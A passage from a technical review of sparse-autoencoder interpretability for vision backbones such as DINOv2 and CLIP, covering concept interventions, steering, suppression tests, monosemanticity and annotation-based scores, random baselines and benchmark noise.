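Untrained networks and repeated training runs would be useful baselines here too. Latents shared with an untrained backbone may reflect only the images. Comparing two versions of the same backbone, trained with different seeds, would give a rough upper limit on how many matches the method can find.

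Synthetic activations can also test whether joint training preserves private concepts. The experimenter creates two sets of activations with some shared causes and some found in only one set, then checks which causes the method recovers. In such an experiment, Dhimoila and colleagues found that training with a translation loss recovered the shared causes without erasing the private ones. Their synthetic data came from a linear model, so the result may not carry over to real activations. Adding known private patterns to real DINOv2 activations at several strengths would show how strong a private concept must be for a universal SAE to recover it.

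## Finding out what a concept represents and whether the model uses it

An atom, whether it belongs to one model or to a shared dictionary, is only a list of numbers, so researchers have to infer its meaning. They usually start with the images and patches on which the latent has its highest codes. This evidence is easy to collect, but it often fits several descriptions and doesn't show whether the concept affects the model's output.

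### What the strongest examples leave out

Properties that occur together in photographs are hard to separate by looking at the top examples. Gu and colleagues describe a DINOv3 latent whose top images show birds with pale tail feathers. The latent could represent the tail's color, its pose, its prominence in the picture or the fact that the bird is flying. A map of the latent's codes doesn't show which, because the color and the pose occupy the same patches.

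Top examples also cover only the upper end of a latent's activation range. Suppose a latent has an activation of 5 on 100 patches of white tail feathers and an activation of 1 on 10,000 patches of other pale surfaces. The top 20 patches all show tail feathers, yet about 95 percent of the latent's total activation comes from the other surfaces.

One way to separate such properties is to change the images. Fel and colleagues blurred images, suppressed shadows with a median filter, kept only fine detail, emphasized edges, or warped the geometry. They then measured how the codes changed for the 100 DINOv2 concepts that contribute most to depth estimation. The concepts fell into three groups, which the researchers associate with perspective lines, shadows, and transitions between sharp and smooth regions. These groups are a rough guide to what the concepts represent, because many concepts responded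 to several manipulations and the manipulations overlap. For example, a blur weakens both texture and the edges of shadows.

### Where a latent is active and what activates it

Attention moves information between patches, so the patch with the highest code may not contain what activated the latent. For example, DINOv2's "Elsewhere" concepts are active around an animal but not on it, and their codes drop to zero if the animal is removed from the picture.

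Fel and colleagues established this with RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records the effect. If x is the image, m a random mask and z_k(x ⊙ m) the latent's code on the masked image, the importance of location i is

Γ_i = E[ z_k(x ⊙ m) | m_i = 1 ]

where m_i = 1 means that the mask leaves location i visible. If the average code is 3 when a rabbit's head is visible, but 1 when a given patch of grass is visible, the head matters more to the latent than that patch of grass does. Fel and colleagues used 8,000 masked versions for each explanation.

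They interpret the concept as a kind of negation, "the object exists, but this token is not the object". The masking experiment supports the claim that the concept depends on the animal, but not necessarily that it represents negation. The SAE uses only about eight latents per token, so the concept may be missing on the animal itself because latents for ears, fur and eyes are used there instead. Gu and colleagues found a similar latent in DINOv3 whose code was weaker on the bird than on the background, but not zero. Scaling a map to its own highest value can make the weaker code look absent.

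In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) looked for such mismatches throughout a large CLIP model. They trained a Matryoshka SAE for each layer on 500 million ImageNet patches. For a given latent and image, they traced the latent's activation back through the SAE encoder and the transformer to estimate how much each input patch contributed to it. They call the resulting map the latent's effective receptive field.

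One of their latents, which they named "Despair", had its highest code on a patch of bare floor. The traced contributions pointed to spilled pills elsewhere in the image, and the latent was active only if the image also contained a frowning face. Another latent seemed to represent an open mouth but also depended on the eyes and nose.

To test these maps, Han and colleagues added patches of the original image to a blank one, starting with those estimated to contribute most. The latent's code recovered faster than when they started with the patches that had the highest codes. The advantage held across layers but was modest for latents that were active on the object they represent. This is direct evidence that the traced patches can activate the latent, although a few patches on a blank background are an unusual input for CLIP.

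They also inspected 100 latents per layer by hand and counted those whose most active patches did not match their effective receptive field. Such latents were rare before layer 9, where all of them were active only on [CLS], and most common at layer 22, at about 14 percent. With 100 latents, the true share could be between about 8 and 22 percent from sampling error alone. The researchers also took the first 100 latents instead of a random sample. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first latents tend to represent the most general concepts, so the share in the whole dictionary could be quite different.

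### Changing one latent and decoding an image

Gu and colleagues' method, Reconstructive SAE Intervention (RecSAEI), shows what a latent represents by changing its code and turning the edited tokens back into a picture. It multiplies the code z_k of latent k by a factor γ and adds only the resulting change to the original activation:

a′ = a + (γ − 1) z_k D_k

At γ = 0 the edit removes the latent's contribution, at γ = 1 nothing changes, and at γ = 2 the contribution doubles.

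Using the SAE's reconstruction of the edited code instead would also add reconstruction error. In the earlier example, an SAE reconstructed the activation (2, 1) as (2.04, 0.72), using a code of 1.5 for the atom (1, 0). Doubling that code should change only the first coordinate, and the formula gives (3.5, 1). The edited reconstruction would be (3.54, 0.72), where reconstruction error has also changed the second coordinate.

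The procedure has four steps:

1. The researcher selects the smallest set of patches that contains at least 80 percent of the latent's total activation in the image, with a minimum of four patches.
2. The edit changes these patch tokens just before the last layer of the backbone.
3. The last layer processes all the tokens.
4. A separate network, trained to reconstruct images from the backbone's patch tokens, decodes the result.

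For the latent with pale tails, raising the code made the tail whiter, so color is a better description than pose or flight.

### Whether the decoded images help

To measure how much the decoded images add, Gu and colleagues tested whether an explanation helps predict a latent's codes on new photographs. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra two photographs and an explanation of a latent, and asked it to choose the photograph with the higher code. The backbone represents the two photographs as very similar overall, but the latent's code is more than six times as high on one as on the other. They tested 1,000 latents for each combination of dataset and backbone, with five pairs of photographs per latent. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

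These are the percentages of correct choices for five of the eight combinations:

| Explanation | NABirds, DINOv3 | NABirds, SigLIP 2 | Cars, DINOv3 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | ImageNet, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence description | 62.8 | 59.8 | 61.5 | 74.1 | 71.1 |
| Top examples | 66.3 | 61.0 | 67.4 | 74.7 | 71.8 |
| Top examples and interventions | 68.2 | 63.8 | 68.4 | 71.4 | 72.3 |
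| Top and bottom examples | 73.0 | 67.9 | 73.2 | 76.9 | 73.5 |
| Top and bottom examples and interventions | 74.8 | 69.2 | 74.3 | 76.2 | 73.9 |

Bottom examples are images on which the latent has low codes. On NABirds with DINOv3, adding them to the top examples raised accuracy by 6.7 points, while adding interventions, which are edited images, raised it by 1.9. Bottom examples also need no decoder, since they are ordinary images that lack the concept.

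Adding interventions to the combination of top and bottom examples still improved accuracy in seven of the eight cases. An accuracy of 73 percent on 5,000 pairs has a standard error of at least 0.6 points, so the smallest gains could be chance, but their consistency makes a small real benefit likely. The exception was ImageNet with DINOv3, where adding interventions to top examples alone also lowered accuracy, from 74.7 to 71.4 percent. Gu and colleagues note that ImageNet's categories are broader, so the top examples already make the choice easier. This would explain a small gain but not a loss, which may have occurred because the decoded images were misleading for these latents.

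Accuracy also depends on which latents are tested. In two smaller tests on NABirds with 200 latents each, accuracy was 70.6 and 63.4 percent with top examples alone. Adding interventions raised it by 1.5 and 2.0 points, so the gain varied less than accuracy itself. In the second test, the evaluator scored 72.9 percent with all the images and 67.1 percent with a one-sentence summary of them, so a short label can lose much of what the images show.

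The main test excluded latents with more than 20 percent of their activation on the background. This avoided trivial cases but also removed latents such as "Elsewhere", for which maps are most misleading and interventions might help most.

Another check is to pass the decoded image through the backbone again and see whether the latent's code has moved in the intended direction. For patch latents, it did so in only 64.4 percent of interventions. In the rest, re-encoding the image did not show the intended increase or decrease in the concept. A visible change in a single decoded image may therefore come from the decoder, and it is safer to look for the same change across several images.

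### Tracing a [CLS] latent to patches

The image decoder uses only patch tokens, so editing the final [CLS] token would not change the picture. RecSAEI instead edits the patch tokens from which [CLS] gathers its information in the last layer. Let y be the code of a [CLS] latent and a_p the token of patch p before that layer. The gradient g_p = ∂y/∂a_p gives the effect of a small change to the patch token on y. The sensitivity of y to patch latent k, and the latent's total score, are

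q_pk = ⟨g_p, D_k⟩

σ_k = Σ_p |z_pk q_pk|

where z_pk is the latent's code on patch p and the sum covers the patches with the largest gradients.

Sensitivity is multiplied by the code because a latent can have high sensitivity on a patch where it is inactive. Suppose a latent for a white stripe has a code of 4 and a sensitivity of 0.5 on one patch, while a latent for a red crest, which the image doesn't contain, has a code of 0 and a sensitivity of 2. The stripe scores 2 and the crest scores 0. When Gu and colleagues ranked latents by sensitivity alone, 96 percent of the top 128 were inactive on the selected patches.

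The edit then moves each selected patch along a combination of the K highest-scoring atoms:

v_p = Σ_k q_pk D_k

a_p′ = a_p + s‖A‖ v_p / √(Σ_p ‖v_p‖²)

Here ‖A‖ is the combined length of the image's patch tokens, so s = 0.03 means a change of 3 percent of that length. For a very small positive s, the edit can only raise y, because the first-order change is proportional to the sum of the squared sensitivities. A higher [CLS] code is therefore expected. The more demanding test is to decode the image, pass it through DINOv3 again, and check whether the code is still higher.

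Gu and colleagues compared this edit with one of equal size that follows the gradient directly:

| Edit | Strength s | Change in [CLS] latent before decoding | Change after decoding and re-encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.01 | 180.9 | 28.7 |
| RecSAEI, K = 256 | 0.01 | 50.7 | 12.6 |
| Gradient | 0.03 | 342.5 | −18.5 |
| RecSAEI, K = 256 | 0.03 | 99.8 | 33.9 |

At the larger strength, the gradient edit had the greatest effect inside the network, but the decoded image activated the latent less than before. So a direction can raise a latent's code without adding the visual pattern that normally activates it. Restricting the edit to atoms of active latents reduced this problem. Across all strengths tested, [CLS] latents moved in the intended direction in 87.0 percent of cases.

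The traced latents also had more effect than others. Steering the highest-scoring patch latents changed the [CLS] latent by 7.70 on average, compared with 0.23 for randomly chosen active latents. The edits to the highest-scoring latents were about four times as large, but their effect was still roughly eight times as strong relative to edit size.

In all three published decompositions, the "Elsewhere" patch latent had the highest score. Gu and colleagues conclude that it is essential for representing the presence of an object. However, the score rises with the latent's code, and this latent's average code in one of the decompositions was 340, the highest of the eight listed. All the images show birds, so its rank does not explain what distinguishes one [CLS] latent from another. Changing this latent alone altered almost the whole picture, and edits with few patch latents had more side effects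 on other [CLS] latents.

### Importance for a class

A latent with a well-tested meaning may still have no effect on a prediction. For a linear classifier, a concept's contribution is easy to calculate. If v_c is the classifier's vector for class c and the SAE reconstructs the activation as a ≈ zD, the class score is approximately

⟨a, v_c⟩ ≈ Σ_k z_k ⟨D_k, v_c⟩

The inner product ⟨D_k, v_c⟩ is the effect of one unit of concept k on the score. Fel and colleagues define the concept's importance as its mean activation times this effect:

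I_k = mean(z_k) · ⟨D_k, v_c⟩

This formula helps explain why "Elsewhere" concepts rank so high, since a weak concept can matter a great deal if it covers a large area. Suppose an "Elsewhere" concept has a code of 0.5 on 200 of 256 patches, while a concept for ears has a code of 5 on three patches. Their mean codes are 0.39 and 0.06. If both have the same effect per unit, the "Elsewhere" concept is almost seven times as important to a classifier that averages the patch tokens.

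The average can also hide concepts that matter in only a few images. A concept that adds 10 to the score of one photograph in a thousand has an importance of 0.01, even if it determines that photograph's label.

By this measure, classification used a larger share of DINOv2's dictionary than segmentation or depth estimation did. Fel and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a classifier for 1,000 classes has more outputs, and so many more vectors for concepts to align with.

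### Deletion and insertion

Concept deletion tests an importance ranking by removing concepts from the code, starting with the one ranked most important, and recording the class score after each removal. If the ranking is good, the score falls quickly. Concept insertion, as *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes it, starts with a vector of zeros and adds concepts back in the same order, so the score should rise quickly if the ranking is good.

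Suppose three concepts contribute 3, 1 and 0.5 to a score of 4.5. Deleting them in that order gives scores of 4.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, with a mean of 1.63. The reverse order gives 4.5, 4, 3 and 0, with a mean of 2.88. A lower mean is better for deletion, and a higher one is better for insertion.

In the example, ranking the concepts by their contributions is best because the contributions add up. Fel and colleagues prove in *A Holistic Approach* that several common importance measures give this optimal order at the penultimate layer, where a linear classifier follows. At earlier layers, later blocks can combine concepts nonlinearly, and in their experiments, importance estimates became less faithful further from the output.

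*FaCT* (2025) compared importance measures by deleting concepts in two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet. On a large dictionary shared by all classes, the paper's own measure did better than saliency and Sobol indices, which earlier work had used with a few concepts per class. The main comparison did not delete a few "always-on" concepts at early layers, but the result also held without this exception.

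*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) argues that it is unclear how to delete a concept. Most tests set the concept's code to zero. For a concept that is active in every image, such as DINOv2's concepts for position, a code of zero is abnormal, and the score may fall because the activation is unlike anything the classifier was trained on. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes the same problem with tests that remove parts of the input. One remedy for those tests is to retrain the model on the altered inputs, but the experiment then measures a different model. Replacing a concept's code with its average is less drastic, though the average may also be unusual for a concept that is normally either strong or absent.

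Deleting concepts one at a time can also miss a concept that has a substitute. If a later layer can recognize a rabbit from either its ears or its tail, the score falls only when both are removed.

### Steering CLIP

Raising a latent to a fixed high value tests what its direction can do to the output. Joseph and colleagues did this for 12,000 latents of an SAE on the last layer of a base-size CLIP model. They set one latent at a time to 150 on every patch and let CLIP choose among 5,000 words. If P_i(w) is the probability of word w for image i before the change and P̃_i(w) the probability after it, the latent's steerability is in effect

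S = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_w ( P̃_i(w) − P_i(w) )²

with n the number of images. If all the probability moves to one word that was unlikely before, S is close to 1. If it spreads evenly over ten such words, S is about 0.1.

At a threshold of 0.1, 1,322 of the 12,000 latents (11 percent) were steerable, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability to a single word. One latent made CLIP predict "dragon", while another spread the probability over words related to helicopters. Many others had little or no effect, or spread the probability over hundreds or thousands of words. Joseph and colleagues suggest that some of these latents may need others to be active too, or that the vocabulary may lack a suitable word. One such latent raised the probability of "sand", "desert" and "beach", but none of them dominated.

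The researchers acknowledge that the score does not measure whether the favored words belong together. It can also be high if steering merely erases a confident original answer.

Steering a quarter of the SAE's latents (12,288) gave access to about 550 words, compared with about 50 for a quarter of the neurons (192). The difference comes from the SAE's larger dictionary. Neurons covered more words per unit, but the SAE still gives a user many more concepts to steer.

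These experiments show that a direction can produce an answer, but not that CLIP relies on it for ordinary images. Suppose a latent adds 2 to the "dragon" score for every unit of its code. At a code of 150, it adds 300, which is enough to determine the answer. If its code on a typical picture of a dragon is 0.01, it adds only 0.02, and CLIP must be recognizing the dragon in some other way. To test whether CLIP relies on a direction, a researcher has to remove the codes that ordinary images already produce.

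### Suppressing concepts in ordinary images

In a photograph of a blue jay, Stevens and colleagues selected the bird's wing, found a CLIP latent whose top images all showed blue feathers, and reduced its code. Like RecSAEI, their method adds the SAE's reconstruction error back, so the rest of the activation stays the same. The predicted species changed from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. The prediction for this photograph therefore depended on the latent, and the change fits the interpretation that the latent represents blue feathers.

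Stevens and colleagues did a similar experiment with DINOv2 and a linear readout that assigns a label to each patch. After they suppressed a latent for sand in all patches, the readout labeled the sandy areas "earth, ground" and "water", and the labels elsewhere hardly changed. They take this as evidence that the SAE's concepts are functionally independent. But if they suppressed the latent by setting it to zero, patches without sand would not change directly, because the latent was already zero there. Their tokens could change only through attention in the last layer, so their stable labels are weak evidence of independence.

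Both experiments rely mostly on chosen examples. A stronger test would suppress the "blue feathers" latent in every blue jay photograph in a test set and count how often the prediction changes. It would also need a control that removes other active latents with contributions of the same size, because any large enough edit can change a prediction.

Joseph and colleagues ran larger suppression tests on CLIP. They selected latents that were more active on images with a misleading property than on images without it, and set them to zero. In the CelebA test, CLIP has to classify the gender of celebrities, and blond hair is misleading. In Waterbirds, the background is misleading. In a typographic attack, someone writes the name of a wrong class on the picture, such as "tiger" on a photograph of something else. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the best layer for CelebA and Waterbirds:

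| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, worst group | 77.78 | 81.11 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 22.43 | 24.61 |
| Typographic attacks, RTA-100 | 66 | 72 |
| Typographic attacks, PAINT | 63 | 67 |
| Typographic attacks, Materzyńska and colleagues' images | 54 | 79 |

On CelebA and Waterbirds, suppressing random latents hardly changed the result, so the gains are not a general effect of removing latents. However, the gains are small. The CelebA percentages are consistent with a group of 180 images, in which the improvement would be six more correct answers. The researchers also chose the best of twelve layers and several SAEs. When they allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4 percent, accuracy in the worst group reached 86.67 percent on CelebA and 36.6 percent on Waterbirds. CLIP still misclassified most of the worst group in Waterbirds, even though there are only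 two possible answers. It may recognize the background through other latents, or the selected latents may cover only part of the concept.

The typographic tests are the clearest evidence that the model uses the concepts, because suppression restored many correct answers. CLIP must have been using these latents, or information they share with others, when it followed the written word. The 495 suppressed latents, about 1 percent of the dictionary, included any whose atom had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with the atom of a selected latent. That threshold allows angles of up to 78 degrees, so some of the 495 may represent things other than text. Suppressing them also lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. This could be because unrelated concepts were removed, or because CLIP uses writing in ordinary photographs, such as the label on a bottle, to recognize what they show.

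## Scoring concepts against human annotations and random baselines

Interventions test one concept at a time, but an SAE may have tens of thousands of latents. To compare whole dictionaries, researchers need scores they can compute automatically for every latent. The two most common measures, R² and L0, do not depend on what the latents mean.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong atoms

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so every SAE had the right size and sparsity. To measure recovery, they compared each true direction with the closest atom.

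When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs captured about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. In the BatchTopK dictionary, only 3 of the 3,200 features had an atom with a cosine above 0.8. When some features were far more common than others, which is closer to real data, all four types captured about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 percent.

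The SAEs mostly recovered the most common features, which helps explain the high R². The most common 9 percent of features in this setup account for about 59 percent of all occurrences, and therefore for roughly that share of the variance, so an SAE can miss nine out of ten features and still reconstruct most of each activation.

The artificial features occur independently, unlike objects in photographs. On another synthetic benchmark, whose features are correlated, TopK again came closest to the true directions, with an average cosine of 0.64 at K = 20. The other three types scored between 0.31 and 0.44, although they captured 77 to 84 percent of the variance.

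### The monosemanticity score

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a score for how similar the images that activate a latent are. They first rescale the latent's activations over a large set of images to run from 0 to 1. If ã_n is the rescaled activation on image n, and s_nm is the cosine similarity of images n and m according to a separate image model, the monosemanticity score is

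MS = Σ_{n≠m} ã_n ã_m s_nm / Σ_{n≠m} ã_n ã_m

This is the average similarity of all pairs of images, with the most weight on pairs in which both images activate the latent strongly. The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, but then a latent active on few images could never reach the high scores the paper reports.

Suppose two pictures of parrots have a similarity of 0.8, and a picture of a ruler has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. A latent with activations of 1 on both parrots and 0 on the ruler scores 0.8. If its activation on the ruler is 0.5, the score drops to (0.8 + 0.05 + 0.05)/2 = 0.45.

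Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on the [CLS] token of a large CLIP model and used DINOv2 to judge similarity. The best latent in each SAE scored between 0.57 and 1.00, while the best neuron scored 0.01. The averages were much lower. At the last layer, a Matryoshka SAE with four latents per dimension averaged 0.23. One with a single latent per dimension averaged 0.16, so the advantage over neurons does not require a larger dictionary. Allowing fewer active latents raised the score but worsened the reconstruction:

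| K | R², percent | Mean monosemanticity score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 60.6 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 66.8 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 74.9 | 0.07 |

The comparison with neurons is less informative than it seems. The neurons averaged 0.0135 at every layer, with almost no variation between them, probably partly because of the rescaling. A neuron usually takes both positive and negative values, so most images end up near the middle of the scale and every pair gets a similar weight. The score is then close to the average similarity of the whole image set, regardless of which images activate the neuron most strongly. Bağcı and colleagues scored only the inputs that most strongly activate each unit and found a much smaller gap in DINOv2.

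Very high scores can also be misleading. A latent active on only two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1. This may be why the best latent in the largest dictionaries scored 1.00 at every layer.

### What people saw in the same images

Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgment by showing people the 16 images that activated each of two units most strongly and asking which set looked more similar and more focused on one thing. The 71 participants judged 1,000 pairs of units, and the majority of three answers decided each pair. People agreed with the score in 79 percent of cases. Agreement was about 56 percent when the two scores differed by less than 0.1. For differences between 0.8 and 0.9, the paper reports 93.5 percent in one place and 100 percent in another.

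The researchers chose pairs to cover small and large score differences about equally, which raises the overall agreement rate. In a dictionary with an average score near 0.2, two latents picked at random would typically differ by about 0.2, and agreement on pairs with that difference was around 70 percent. Participants saw only the images that activated each latent most strongly, so their answers do not show whether a latent means the same thing at weaker activations.

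The score depends on how the second model represents similarity. The average neuron scored 0.01 with DINOv2 as the second model and 0.48 with CLIP, while the Matryoshka SAE with four latents per dimension scored 0.23 with DINOv2 and 0.62 with CLIP. The SAE scored higher in both cases, but scores computed with different second models are not comparable. DINOv2 might also produce a low score for CLIP's accident latent, because a cartoon of a crash looks unlike a photograph of one. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes an alternative that needs neither a second model nor concept labels.

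The score also favors narrow concepts. In a Matryoshka SAE that Pach and colleagues trained on photographs of plants, animals and other organisms, the average score rose from 0.06 in the first, most general group of latents to 0.24 in the last. A latent for all plants would have a clear meaning, but the images that activate it would differ more from one another than those for a single species.

### Matching latents to labels

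In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compare latents with existing human labels for photographs. They use CUB, a set of bird photographs labeled with 312 attributes such as bill shape, and COCO, a set of photographs labeled with 80 kinds of object. They treat each latent as a yes-or-no detector that fires on an image if the latent's code for that image is above zero.

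To compare a detector with an attribute, they use the F1 score. Precision P is the share of the detector's images that have the attribute, recall R is the share of the attribute's images that the detector finds, and

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An SAE may split one attribute across several latents, so Klotz and colleagues also match small groups. They pick the latent that best fits the attribute, set aside the images it covers, and pick another latent for the rest. The group fires if any of its latents does. The search stops when a new latent doesn't improve F1, or when the group reaches a maximum size, usually three.

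Suppose an attribute is present in images 1 to 4. One latent fires on images 1 and 2, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. Another fires on images 3 to 5 and has an F1 of 0.57. Together they fire on all five images, with a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89. The paper's algorithm joins latents with OR, as in this example, but its formula for the final score joins them with AND, which would leave no images here.

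Averaging F1 over all attributes gives the matching score. A larger dictionary offers more chances for an accidental match, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Matching attributes to groups of latents consistently improved the score. Taking the latents with the best individual F1 worked much worse than choosing them step by step, because the best individual latents tend to fire on the same images. For a Matryoshka SAE with 2,048 latents, trained on CLIP's activations for COCO, groups of up to ten latents chosen step by step had an adjusted score of 0.40, while the ten best individual latents together scored 0.16.

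All the SAEs scored well below a supervised linear classifier trained on the same activations. The backbones therefore contain information about these attributes that the SAEs do not isolate in a few latents.

### Pairs of images that differ in one attribute

A latent can match a label because it detects something that often appears with the labeled object. In one published example, the four images that most strongly activate a latent matched to "sports ball" all show tennis scenes, and one contains no visible ball. To tell whether the latent responds to the ball or its surroundings, a researcher needs images in which only one of them changes.

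Klotz and colleagues made such images with the image editor Flux2. Their synCUB set has 2,933 pairs in which one attribute of a bird changes, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one. Their synCOCO set has 2,534 pairs in which the editor removes one kind of object from a scene. People checked every synCOCO pair and the synCUB pairs that a classifier had flagged as doubtful. In a blind recheck, they rejected about 11 percent of the unflagged pairs, so some errors remain.

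For each pair, let δ_add be 1 if the latents matched to the new attribute start firing after the edit, −1 if they stop, and 0 if nothing changes. Let δ_rem be the same for the attribute that the edit removes. The perturbation score, which Klotz and colleagues call TAPAScore, uses the averages over all pairs:

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Suppose that in ten edits from plain to spotted, the "spotted" latents start firing in six and stay the same in four, so Δ_add is 0.6. The "plain" latents stop firing in five, start in one and stay the same in four, so Δ_rem is −0.4. The score is 1.0 out of a possible 2. For synCOCO, where nothing is added, the maximum is 1.

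The edits also changed latents matched to unedited attributes, in 21 percent of cases for the birds and 12 percent for the scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low. Some of these changes may be legitimate, since "yellow head" and "yellow throat" could share a latent for yellow, but they also mean the matched latents are not fully specific.

### CLIP, DINOv2 and the size of the dictionary

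The researchers trained four types of SAE on the final [CLS] token of a large CLIP model and a small DINOv2 model, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents. The table shows which dictionary sizes gave the best results on the bird data:

| SAE type | CLIP, matching | CLIP, edited pairs | DINOv2, matching | DINOv2, edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 512 | similar to matching | 512 | little change with size |
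| Matryoshka | 256 | similar to matching | 256 | largest sizes |
| TopK | 2,048 | small sizes, then a sharp drop | 2,048 | 256 to 512 |
| JumpReLU | 4,096 | little change with size | 4,096 | 256 to 512 |

On COCO with CLIP, matching improved up to about 512 to 1,024 latents and then leveled off, while the response to edits dropped at larger sizes for every SAE type except Matryoshka. The drop was mild with DINOv2. Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderate dictionary sizes are best, because large dictionaries can match the labels without responding correctly to the edits. Across the SAEs for CLIP, the matching and edit-response scores rose together on birds but were nearly unrelated on COCO when groups of latents were allowed.

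This advice may not apply to the much larger dictionaries in other studies. CLIP's activation here has 1,024 dimensions, so dictionaries of 256 or 512 latents are not overcomplete. CUB also has only about 6,000 training photographs, and each gives a single [CLS] vector. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, the reconstruction error on test birds rose with dictionary size, which suggests overfitting. Overfitting cannot explain the drop on COCO, where larger dictionaries reconstructed better. The limit of three latents per attribute could contribute to that drop, because three latents cover less of a concept when a large dictionary splits it into ten.

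The results also don't show which backbone has the more interpretable concepts. The CLIP model is much larger than the DINOv2 model, and the experiment covers only the [CLS] token.

### Which scores can recognize an untrained SAE

A score that is supposed to measure learned concepts should drop when the SAE has learned nothing. Klotz and colleagues tested this on CLIP by comparing trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random codes:

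- Their matching score dropped clearly in both cases, and the perturbation score fell to nearly zero.
- The monosemanticity score, averaged over all latents, hardly changed on either dataset.
- The feature monosemanticity score (FMS), which measures how well latents predict labeled attributes, hardly changed on CUB but did drop on COCO.
- CKNNA, which measures whether images keep the same nearest neighbors in the SAE's codes, dropped for random codes but was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

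The last result is less surprising given that multiplying activations by a random matrix roughly preserves the distances between them, so images that were close together tend to stay close. The same property can make random latents look meaningful. Similar images have similar activations, so the images farthest along a random direction may well resemble each other.

Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the test of the monosemanticity score is somewhat unfair, because the score is meant to rate individual latents. A high score still shows that a latent's images look alike to the judge, but not that training the SAE was necessary to find them.

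### SAEs with random parts

An untrained SAE is an easy opponent. Korznikov and colleagues built harder ones by training SAEs with one part fixed or nearly fixed at random values. They tested these on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Variance captured | Detecting a concept with one latent | Causal editing |
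|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Random, fixed atoms | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Atoms kept near a random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random, fixed encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The editing test replaces some of a word's latents to change one fact without changing others, such as the country Paris is in but not the language spoken there. The researchers also measured interpretability automatically. A language model described each latent from its strongest examples, and another copy used the description to predict which of 100 text passages activate the latent. Random guessing would be right half the time. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90, and the SAE whose atoms stayed near their random start scored 0.88.

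Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current measures cannot be used to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the measures, not of SAEs in general. The results support the conclusion, but the strongest "random" baseline is not fully random. Each of its atoms had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so training could point a component of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. An atom could therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature, while two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

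This baseline also has a fully trained encoder, and the interpretability test depends on which passages activate a latent, not on the direction of its atom. With a random encoder, only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. Across both models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of captured variance, 21 of 30 for concept detection and 20 of 30 for editing.

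SAEs may represent concepts in groups of latents, so tests of single latents could miss what training adds. Korznikov and colleagues therefore repeated the detection test with the best five latents. The trained SAEs led the best baseline by 3 to 8 percent, so using groups of this size did not change the result much.

### Whether the result carries over to vision

There is much less evidence for vision. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random SAEs on a base-size CLIP model, using Prisma's published weights for four layers, but they judged the latents only by looking at images. Some trained latents at layers 3 and 9 had clearer meanings than the random ones, while many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They did not run the numerical tests or try the partly random SAEs on CLIP.

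The untrained SAE in the study by Klotz and colleagues clearly failed both of their tests, which gives some reason for optimism. However, both tests use only the codes, so an SAE with random atoms and a trained encoder might pass them, just as such SAEs did well on language models. Running these tests on the partly random SAEs would show whether learned atoms matter for the result.

Another kind of baseline trains the SAE as usual, but on a backbone that has learned nothing. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs found features even in transformers with random weights. Those features must come from the data, the architecture or the SAE, because the transformer was untrained. For a vision transformer, a researcher could also train an SAE on a trained backbone's activations for images of pure noise. If the resulting latents looked as coherent as those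 from an SAE trained on photographs, that coherence would be weak evidence about how the backbone represents photographs.

### Noise in the benchmarks

A sensible test can still be too noisy to rank SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs on language models, by running each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. One test, targeted probe perturbation, deletes a concept's latents and measures whether this harms detection of that concept more than detection of others. With 50 latents deleted, the average score was 0.094, and a difference between two SAEs tested once each would have to be at least 0.083 to be reliable. The steadiest test, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets to measure how well a few latents detect a concept. Its average score was 0.800, and a difference of 0.008 would be reliable.

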